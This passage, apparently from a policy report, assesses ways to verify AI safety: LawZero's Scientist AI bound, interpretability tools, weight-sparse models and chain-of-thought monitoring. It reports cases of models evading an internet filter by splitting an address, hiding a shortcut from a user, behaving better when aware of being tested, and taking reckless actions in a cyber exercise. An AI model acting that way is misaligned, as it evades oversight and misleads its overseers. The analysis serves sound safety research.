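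LawZero gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. LawZero does not give the risk of harm without an answer, but if it were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

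The rule treats silence as the safe choice, but engineers running an electricity grid in a storm may fail to prevent a blackout if they receive no forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such settings need a separate analysis.

They also want to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks other AI systems. An agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm under every plausible reading of the safety rules, and the scaffold would block the action if the risk was too high. This role is more commercially realistic than replacing agents, because companies could keep selling them. But according to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, or the agent may find a way around it.

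### The safety bound

If training reached the posterior exactly, the only remaining question would be whether the posterior assigns enough probability to the relevant hazards. In practice, training ends before that point, and the imperfect predictor it produces might underestimate the probability of the harms the guardrail checks for. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability that training has produced such a predictor.

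The theorem compares using the guarded predictor with a policy of always staying silent. If use raises the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, the predictor counts as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal error *J*, and define two numbers. `R_shell` is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random. `C_bad` is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every training step *t*,

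```
probability that the predictor at step t is dangerous  ≤  C_bad × R_shell
```

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than `R_shell`, and training multiplies it by at most `C_bad`. The share in each band therefore never exceeds `C_bad` × `R_shell`, and neither does the average over all bands. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

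Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. The theorem requires only that `C_bad` be finite, so it could be a factor of a billion. The bound in the example would then be 1, which doesn't limit the probability.

Bengio and colleagues argue that `R_shell` is small because the kind of disaster they consider requires many errors that fit together. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger across many questions while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in its band. They argue that `C_bad` is small because training contains no signal favouring the dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would have to come from an accidental correlation with something training does respond to.

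An appendix gives a geometric version of this argument. A predictor answers an astronomical number of questions, so it can err in an astronomical number of independent ways, only a few of which matter to a given harm. In a space with that many dimensions, errors that happen to line up with those few directions are exponentially rare. The appendix also says the argument could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change a great deal while barely worsening *J*, because such errors may be common.

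### Twenty errors or one flaw

To illustrate with invented numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a harm occurs only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 20 separate answers. If each underestimate has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the probability of all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But suppose one trained predictor in a thousand has a single flaw that makes it underestimate the danger in every answer. The probability of harm is then about 0.001. Requiring 40 underestimates instead of 20 would lower the first probability to 10⁻⁴⁰ but leave the second at about 0.001.

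The paper has a similar example without a shared flaw. A chatbot could harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each error has a 1% chance and all the errors are independent, the probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not assume independence, so it would still hold if the errors had a common cause. But `R_shell` or `C_bad` would then be large, making the bound useless.

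Errors in a neural network often share a cause, because the same weights produce every answer. A network that has learned to underrate the danger of one industrial solvent will probably underrate similar ones. But a network that underrated all harms would score badly in training, because the design requires a good share of the training questions to be about safety. A narrower flaw is more troublesome if it barely reduces accuracy overall but skews answers in one direction on the questions that matter. A habit of treating very rare harms as impossible might be such a flaw. The argument depends on how often training produces these flaws, which nobody has shown.

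The bound would not reflect some shared errors, because the posterior determines what counts as dangerous in the theorem. If the dataset contains almost nothing about a certain hazard, the posterior underrates it too. A predictor that agrees with the posterior then counts as safe, regardless of what actually happens.

Bengio and colleagues class that as an honest mistake and exclude it from their argument. They also exclude misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, deployments in which several predictors interact, and cases where someone has rigged the data or the prior. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the technician who wires the grid forecaster to the switches, or many ordinary engineering failures.

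They also depend on the assumption that an ideal predictor behind its guardrail would itself be safe over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because a user might obtain a dangerous recipe in fifty harmless-looking pieces, each of which raises the risk by less than the guardrail's threshold. According to the paper, developers must check or assume this condition for each harm and each deployment.

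LawZero's public statements go further than the theorem, which supports only the conclusion that hidden goals are improbable if dangerous predictors are rare and training does not favour them. *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes that the training "does not produce a schemer". LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, although it also describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions.

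### A predictor that models itself

Critics of the 2025 paper doubted its claim that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness. They argued that a capable enough predictor would form hypotheses about itself. A system that predicts the world well will have to predict AI systems, including itself.

The 2025 reply was mostly to keep the system from reasoning about itself. The system would keep no memory between questions, and the questions would avoid mentioning it or, where they could not, would stipulate a world in which it had no influence. The guardrail in the 2026 paper works only if the predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, so training has to include questions about those effects. The paper therefore argues instead that a system can represent an agent, even itself, without acting as one, and that training gives it no reason to act on what it knows.

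A network might still develop an internal process with aims that nobody rewarded. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down and so starts with a lower probability. But that penalty applies to the theories the system considers, not to a process in the network's weights. The later paper acknowledges this difference and argues that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's stated reasons or produce the coordinated errors that the theorem covers. It also acknowledges that a network may encode beliefs it cannot express in words, which the stated reasons would miss. For those beliefs, the safety argument again depends entirely on `R_shell` and `C_bad`.

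Asking the predictor for plans raises a related problem. If someone asks for the steps most likely to cure a cancer, the plan might include building an agent or sacrificing something the user forgot to mention. The 2025 paper acknowledges that searching for high-probability plans could reproduce the dangers of reward maximisation even without a reward. It proposes having a guardrail check the plans, so the safety of this use depends more on the guardrail's judgement than on the predictor's lack of goals.

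### Cost and delay

Developers would have to train the full form of Scientist AI from random weights, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. They would need to convert an enormous body of text into contextualised records and pay for a new frontier-scale training run, with methods that researchers have tried only on small problems. For much the same reasons, the design has a high safety tax in the first section's comparison of safety techniques.

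Critics also make a version of Gwern's argument that an agent learns faster because it can choose its own experiments, which also help it tell causes from correlations. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor can rank experiments by how informative they would be, and people can then carry them out. Ordinary code can run searches and feed in the results. They also expect the system to need less real data than a language model, because it would learn compact theories of how the world works and then practise on synthetic examples generated from them. For example, a program given the rules of Go, which fit on a page, became superhuman by playing itself. However, according to the 2025 paper, this approach has generally done less well when a system has to learn the rules.

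Because the full system might arrive too late, the 2025 plan includes a short-term version, a guardrail made by further training an existing language model to explain what might go wrong with a request. This version could be ready much sooner and might be useful, but it would keep whatever the original model had learned from imitating people, and the 2026 theorem would not apply to it. A regulator could easily encounter both systems under the same name.

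Falling behind the best agents matters more for a guardrail than for a research tool. A predictor two years behind them could still help a chemist, but by the 2025 paper's standard it would be too weak to supervise them.

### The evidence so far

The 2026 paper proposes several experiments but contains none, and its press release reports no results either. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scales, but gave no findings. The 2025 paper cites earlier successes in training networks to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Those theories covered single domains and were short enough for networks much smaller than today's leading models. These successes are some evidence that the method can work, but very little evidence about whether a general predictor trained this way stays free of goals.

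According to *Beyond AGI*, a summary from the United Nations University (UNU), the 2025 paper calls on governments to mandate non-agentic designs for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance. The paper's abstract, executive summary and conclusion contain no such call. In the abstract, Bengio and his colleagues hope that policymakers will "favor this safer path", and elsewhere they write that preventing misuse will take legislation and treaties as well as technology. They also suggest that specialised agents might operate safely if their abilities are narrow enough, and they include medical diagnosis among the narrow systems that a guardrail could supervise. An official who relied on UNU's summary to cite Bengio in support of a mandate would be crediting him with a proposal that he and his colleagues do not appear to have made.

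### What an inspector could check

An inspector with full access could read the training code to see whether the network started from random weights and whether anything in the objective rewards approval or outcomes. A sample of the dataset would show whether the developers labelled claims as things someone said rather than as facts, and the scaffold's code would show its criteria for choosing and withholding answers. The inspector could also ask the predictor whether a statement is true and whether a certain person would say it, or ask the same question in two languages. Comparing the answers should expose a predictor that confuses what is true with what people say.

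The rule about consequences is hard to enforce because it covers more than code. The 2026 paper also forbids letting the results of deployment influence the selection of future predictors. A company breaks this rule if it sells two versions and keeps the one its customers prefer. Competition between companies can have the same effect. If several companies sell predictors and the ones that flatter their customers survive, selection has happened across the market, and an inspector who examines any single company will find nothing wrong.

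After approval, the inspector also cannot tell whether the guardrail is still in use. The guardrail is outside the network, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the predictor without it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to Scientist AI will have to be "restricted and regulated", a condition that applies to everyone who holds a copy.

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute the theorem's `R_shell` or `C_bad` directly in practice, and that outside testing can hardly certify the formal version of consequence invariance. They suggest training many predictors and searching among those with similar error for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be much weaker evidence, because each full-scale run is very expensive and so the sample would be small. Even if inspectors could recognise every dangerous predictor, finding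 none in 30 runs would rule out only rates above about one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence.

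## Looking inside ordinary models: does interpretability scale?

An inspector who could read what a network had learned would not need to train thirty copies and search them for a dangerous one. Developers would not need to retrain their models from scratch either, because most interpretability researchers study the kind of model that companies already sell. If these researchers' methods covered a whole model, a regulator could inspect only the trained model and leave its design to the developers.

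As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An inspector who has the model's weights can print all of them, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A single activation often stands for several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

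The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It can store "cat" as (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "bridge" as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions at equal angles. If the first neuron reads −0.5, the concept could be "car" or "bridge", and the second neuron's value is needed to tell which. The scheme works while few concepts are present at once. If all three are present, they sum to (0, 0), the same reading as when none are present.

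A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers train it to convert the activations *x* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then to rebuild *x* from those features:

```
f  =  ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂  =  W_dec f + b_dec

minimise   ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ (f₁ + f₂ + ... + f_m)
```

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The squared term measures how badly the rebuilt activations x̂ match the originals. The other term charges a price, λ, for feature activity, so the autoencoder has a reason to describe each activation with few features. (Researchers also fix the length of each column of `W_dec`. Otherwise training could avoid the charge by shrinking the features and enlarging the weights.)

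Suppose the autoencoder in the example has learned the three directions as the columns of `W_dec`. The features (0, 1, 0) then rebuild "car" exactly, and so do (1, 2, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for (0, 1, 0) and 4λ for (1, 2, 1), so training favours the first, which uses only the "car" direction. Training doesn't label this direction "car", so a person or another language model has to name it afterwards by looking at what activates it.

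There is no correct value for λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but loses more of the original activations.

### Millions of features

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them never activated in a large sample of text. Some of the others were very specific. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers held it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The features did not cover everything the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

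The following month, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer typically left a model performing as if it had been trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole calculation requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the loss larger still.

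Bushnaq also explained why outsiders rarely noticed. Papers usually reported the rise in prediction error on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. For a language model, the first rise is much worse because the last small improvements take the most compute.

In March 2025, Anthropic tried to connect features into explanations with a method called circuit tracing. Researchers replace part of a model's calculation with readable features and draw a graph of how those features influenced one another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and made "Austin" a more likely answer. When they swapped in features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the graph had captured a real step in the calculation. But each graph covers only one prompt, and the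 researchers could satisfactorily explain only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Two laboratories lower their aims

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' messages. It compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The probe performed almost perfectly, even on kinds of message not in its examples, while classifiers using a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority.

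The comparison slightly understates the potential value of autoencoders, since a probe can find only what somebody thought to label. An autoencoder could in principle find a problem that nobody had imagined. But if it can't match a simple probe on a known problem, an inspector has little reason to trust it to find unknown ones.

By December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Smith calls "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researchers now choose problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and they measure progress by experiment.

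Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been more hopeful that April. He set his company the goal of interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that the company had met this goal, because they would need to count all the problems, including those the tools missed.

Anthropic's own team has since changed direction too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes a shift from trying to decompose a model completely into readable parts to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people are becoming less able to monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's other reasons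 include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened.

Some researchers think both laboratories gave up on the larger aim too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. In InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers studied closely, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also says that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could study a network directly, without an autoencoder and the losses it introduces.

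Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in it, having discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The reply also quotes one of Goodfire's main figures, which is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a language model's prediction error by only 2.9%. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even 2.9% could correspond to a considerable loss of compute in a strong model. An inspector who could name every neuron would still have to work out what the neurons do together on untested inputs.

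### Correcting errors in medical triage

Inspectors would also like to know whether understanding a model lets anyone fix it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on the task of deciding which patients' messages need urgent attention, where missing a danger can kill. The test used 400 messages. Physicians had judged that 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were harmless.

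An ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues then trained linear probes on its activations. The best probe ranked a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless message 98.2% of the time, so the model apparently contained the information to do much better.

The researchers tried to get that information into the answers by changing the model's internal numbers while it ran. With a sparse autoencoder, they raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. Activation patching and the "separator vector" are nearly the same method, applied at neighbouring layers. Both add the average difference between the internal numbers for hazards the model had caught and those for hazards it had missed. In a second model, Steerling-8B, which was built to route its calculations through concepts with human-readable names, the researchers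 adjusted those concepts. The table gives the best result for each method, with random concepts as a comparison.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
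| Separator vector (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the separator vector left 76% of the errors uncorrected. Adjusting the named concepts had about the same effect as adjusting random ones, and it worked best when the researchers turned the hazard concepts off, which is the opposite of what one would want.

The gap between what the model represented and what it did is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They calculated that figure by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score, which are different kinds of measure. They also scored the model's answers by searching for keywords. A better search raises the detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the supposed misses may have been sound advice phrased in ways the original search didn't catch.

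The probe's task may have been easier than it seems, because physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that detected only whether a physician had invented the message would score about 83% on the same ranking measure. The improvement from there to 98.2% presumably reflects something about the hazards themselves.

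The autoencoder result is the least informative. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 62,662 activations, whereas OpenAI trained its GPT-4 autoencoder on billions. The Basu autoencoder was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once. Editing its features changed no outputs, even when the researchers chose the features at random. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the edits, but the outputs would also have stayed the same if the edits had never taken effect.

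The remaining, fairly modest finding is that changing a model's activations is an unreliable way to correct it. Orgad and colleagues cite similar evidence from AxBench, a benchmark in which simple prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Basu and colleagues suggest instead using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. They also want regulators to require evidence that a tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than presume it from a model's transparency, as they believe the EU's AI Act does.

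### What internal readouts found in 2026

The best recent evidence for interpretability comes from looking for problems rather than repairing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. It doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but in tests they became more informative as training went on.

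Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. They also ran an automated exercise in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the new readouts did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the data that caused the misbehaviour.

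Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report of test results published with the model in June, shows how a laboratory uses these tools. Anthropic ran linear probes for dishonesty, cheating and similar problems on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. A Claude model then investigated the worst cases using the plain-language readouts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

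In one test, Mythos 5 was told not to use the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web address. In its visible reasoning, it described the next step as checking whether the network was reachable. But the command it wrote split the address into fragments, beginning "ht" and "tps://", that the filter would not recognise. The readout at that point described a trick to get past the filter. In another case, a coding agent found the finished solution in a project's history, used it, and left this out of its report to the user. The readout described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice.

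A careful person could have spotted the split address without any readout, but the readout suggested that the model represented the step as an evasion, which an innocent mistake would not explain. A probe for boredom flagged the coding case, almost by accident. Anthropic warns that the readouts can hallucinate and that they show which ideas a model associates with its situation, not necessarily what it is reasoning about. They are useful leads, but an investigator has to confirm them in some other way.

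Readouts may be most valuable where a model behaves differently under test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it covers one task and took a couple of days' work, but it suggests that a government tester could record a misleadingly low rate if the model can recognise the test.

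Anthropic now uses internal readouts to measure a model's awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the readouts linked this awareness to an actual choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator knows that the test results are distorted but not how to correct them.

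The tools are still changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, another way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers. It groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If an agency wrote a particular tool into its rules, that tool would probably be out of date within a year.

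### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

An investigator needs only one case to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism. They identify the activations that seem responsible, change them, and check that the behaviour changes as predicted, as Anthropic did in its Texas and California example. The finding is valid even if the tool misses most of what happens inside the model.

To show that a model contains no harmful mechanism, an investigator needs a tool that covers the whole model and can detect mechanisms nobody has described. The conclusion must also hold for inputs nobody has tried. For example, someone who searched Anthropic's 34 million features for a particular London borough and found nothing might have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about it.

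An audit that finds a problem provides much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a serious hidden problem, and that an audit catches 60% of those problems and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds something, the model certainly has a problem. If it finds nothing, the probability of a problem falls only from 10% to about 4%. That estimate depends on the catch rate, which researchers can measure only on problems that they planted or later discovered. A problem that arose during training may be harder to find than a planted one.

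Anthropic described its probing of Mythos 5 as much more comprehensive than for earlier releases, and its June audit found that the model sometimes took reckless actions while internally representing them as transgressions. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The audit had not established how far the model's recklessness would go. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

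Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly argues that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, which concern earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, the training of the current models, and the tests on those models. On each ground alone, Anthropic rates the problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The four together could make a strong case, but they may share a flaw, as the errors in Scientist AI's safety bound can. A blind spot in the tests would hide the same problem in both the current and earlier models, so two of the four arguments would fail together.

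In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), reviewers at METR agree that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

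Interpretability cannot yet show that a large model has no harmful mechanisms, so an audit that found nothing in the automatic grid switcher's network would not justify approving it. Nor would it justify a general rule that treated ordinary models as safe once someone had inspected them. But an agency could refuse approval, order a repair or withdraw a product if an audit confirmed even one harmful mechanism. After a blackout, the agency could use the same methods to find out whether the switcher had misread a sensor or had been pursuing a better score on some internal test.

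For either purpose the agency would need access to the weights, which Orgad and colleagues note most of the methods require. It would also have to ask how the developer had used its own probes. Anthropic says it never trained Mythos 5 directly on probe scores, which might have taught the model to score well on the probe while keeping the problem. It did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had revealed. Such fixes are sensible, but a developer that keeps making them until its probes detect no more problems may also end up with a model whose remaining problems are the ones the probes cannot detect.

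## Models built to be readable

All of those tools try to interpret a network after ordinary training has made it hard to follow. Developers could instead train models that are easier to follow from the start, and two such designs are definite enough for a regulator to name in a rule. The first is weight-sparse networks, which have so few connections that people can trace what each one does. The second is models that write out their intermediate reasoning steps in words. Weight-sparse networks exist only as small research models. Nearly all leading models already reason in writing, but that writing is becoming less informative.

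### Removing most of the connections

Almost all language models are built on a kind of neural network called a transformer. In an ordinary, or "dense", network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and a weight of zero means there is no connection.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained so that most of their weights are zero. After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer as training goes on, until only about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models.

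The aim is to discourage superposition, in which a network spreads concepts across many neurons. A dense network can easily do this because each neuron receives input from the whole layer before it. If a neuron has only a few dozen connections, spreading a concept uses up connections that the network needs for other things, so training tends to put each concept in one place.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it when the rest of the model was frozen at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.

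### How a model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One sparse model picks the matching mark with 12 parts and 9 connections.

Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. The detector neuron is positive for either kind of mark. The type neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head looks back over the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and copies information from them. The detector determines which token the head looks at, and the type neuron supplies what it copies. With invented numbers, the calculation for `print('hello` is:

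```
token               print     ('      hello
detector              0        1        0
type                  0       −1        0
share of attention   0.02     0.96     0.02

output  =  0.02 × 0  +  0.96 × (−1)  +  0.02 × 0  =  −0.96
```

The output is negative, so the model closes with a single mark. If the text had opened with a double mark, the type would have been +1 and the output +0.96.

Another circuit shows how this kind of understanding could help an inspector. A Python list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets, so the model must keep track of how many are open. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, the same as one open bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long enough nested list for a simple one. When Gao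 and colleagues tried some long lists, the model closed them wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability. Knowing the mechanism let people predict a failure on inputs that nobody had tried, which is hard to do with the tools for reading ordinary models.

Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked three tasks that looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out other parts with 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

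### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but save little work when a sparse model's zeros are scattered through a block. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost at least $10 billion.

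Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights. They conclude that it will be infeasible to train a readable frontier model from scratch this way, and hope instead to build a series of readable models for research, up to about GPT-3's ability. Their results give some reason for that hope, because enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to read.

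They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between the two at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model also changed the dense model's answer. The evidence so far comes from two simple tasks, but if the method works more widely, developers might build a readable counterpart to a commercial model for one important matter, such as deception, and leave the rest unexplained.

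Follow-up work in 2026 tested how much of a sparse model people can explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off single weights and asked a language model to describe when each one mattered. They then checked the descriptions on fresh text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. That is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the remaining connections still had no reliable short description. (Some of them may make sense as part of a larger circuit.)

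Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in the main part of each layer but uses only eight at a time. In most of the examples they examined, a few dozen neurons or fewer could reproduce the model's prediction, and the median was 12. They found that a moderately wider network could make up for having fewer active neurons, which suggests a smaller penalty than Gao and colleagues report. But the model has only five layers, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at commercial scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists size and computing requirements as obstacles to weight-sparse training.

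*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues, without experiments, that developers should build sparsity and separable parts into models so that auditors, insurers and buyers can check them. An inspector could easily enforce a minimum share of zero weights by counting them, but the count would not show that anyone can explain the remaining weights. At a hundred times the computation, the requirement would also effectively ban most of the products it covered.

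### Reasoning in words and in vectors

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Requiring it would not force developers to redesign today's products, because they already train models to reason this way to make them better at hard problems.

Transformers need to write out their reasoning on hard problems because of how they are built. A token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late result can get back to the early layers only if the model writes a token, which then becomes new input. If a network can do 60 steps in one pass, each depending on the last, and a plan takes 600, the model must write down intermediate results at least nine times, and a monitor (usually another AI model) can read them.

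In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, called the ability to read a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They argue that the gravest harms would probably take long planning, which in a transformer has to pass through the text it writes. People can usually understand that text because models learned to write from human language. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, and they expect this to be less dependable than when the task requires it.

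The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the network keeps its intermediate results as vectors (long lists of numbers) and feeds them back into itself without turning them into words. This has a practical advantage, because writing discards most of what the network has computed at each step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits.

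A looped transformer is a partial version of this. It sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that studies have found looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends measuring opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of dependent steps a network can do without writing anything down. If each layer counts as one step, an ordinary network of 60 layers has a depth of 60. If 20 of those layers run eight times each, the depth is 40 + 160 = 200, and the network needs to write notes at only two points in the 600-step plan instead of nine.

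Reasoning done in vectors may become readable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes on a latent-reasoning model detected misaligned reasoning even though the output looked fine. But researchers had deliberately tampered with that model, so they knew what to look for. Ordinary models also leave some of their reasoning unwritten. As they grow, they do more of their reasoning within a single pass, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). Latent-reasoning and ordinary models therefore differ in degree, and a rule that separates them needs a threshold.

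### How often models mention what influenced them

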